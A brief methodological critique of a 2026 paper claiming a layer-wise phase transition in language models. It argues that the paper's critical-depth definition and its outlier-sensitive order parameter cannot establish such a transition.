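*Latent Object Permanence* (Alpay and Kilictas, 2026) proposes a phase transition across the layers of a language model. It defines the critical depth as where the order parameter changes most between neighbouring layers. Any uneven curve has a largest step, so this definition gives a critical depth whether or not there is a transition. Finer sampling can't show whether there is one, because there is nothing to measure between one layer and the next.

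The order parameter measures how strongly a layer's activity is concentrated in a few numbers. It is 0 if all the numbers have the same size and close to 1 if only one of them is nonzero. In a model with 30 billion weights, it jumped from about 0.69 to 0.90 near layer 20. A single extreme value can raise it a lot. For 4,096 random numbers with a bell-shaped distribution, it is about 0.20, and replacing one of them with a value 200 times their standard deviation raises it to 0.74.

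Alpay and Kilictas hypothesize a finite-size scaling formula but don't report fitting it to data. Their models also come from several families, so they differ in design and training data as well as size.
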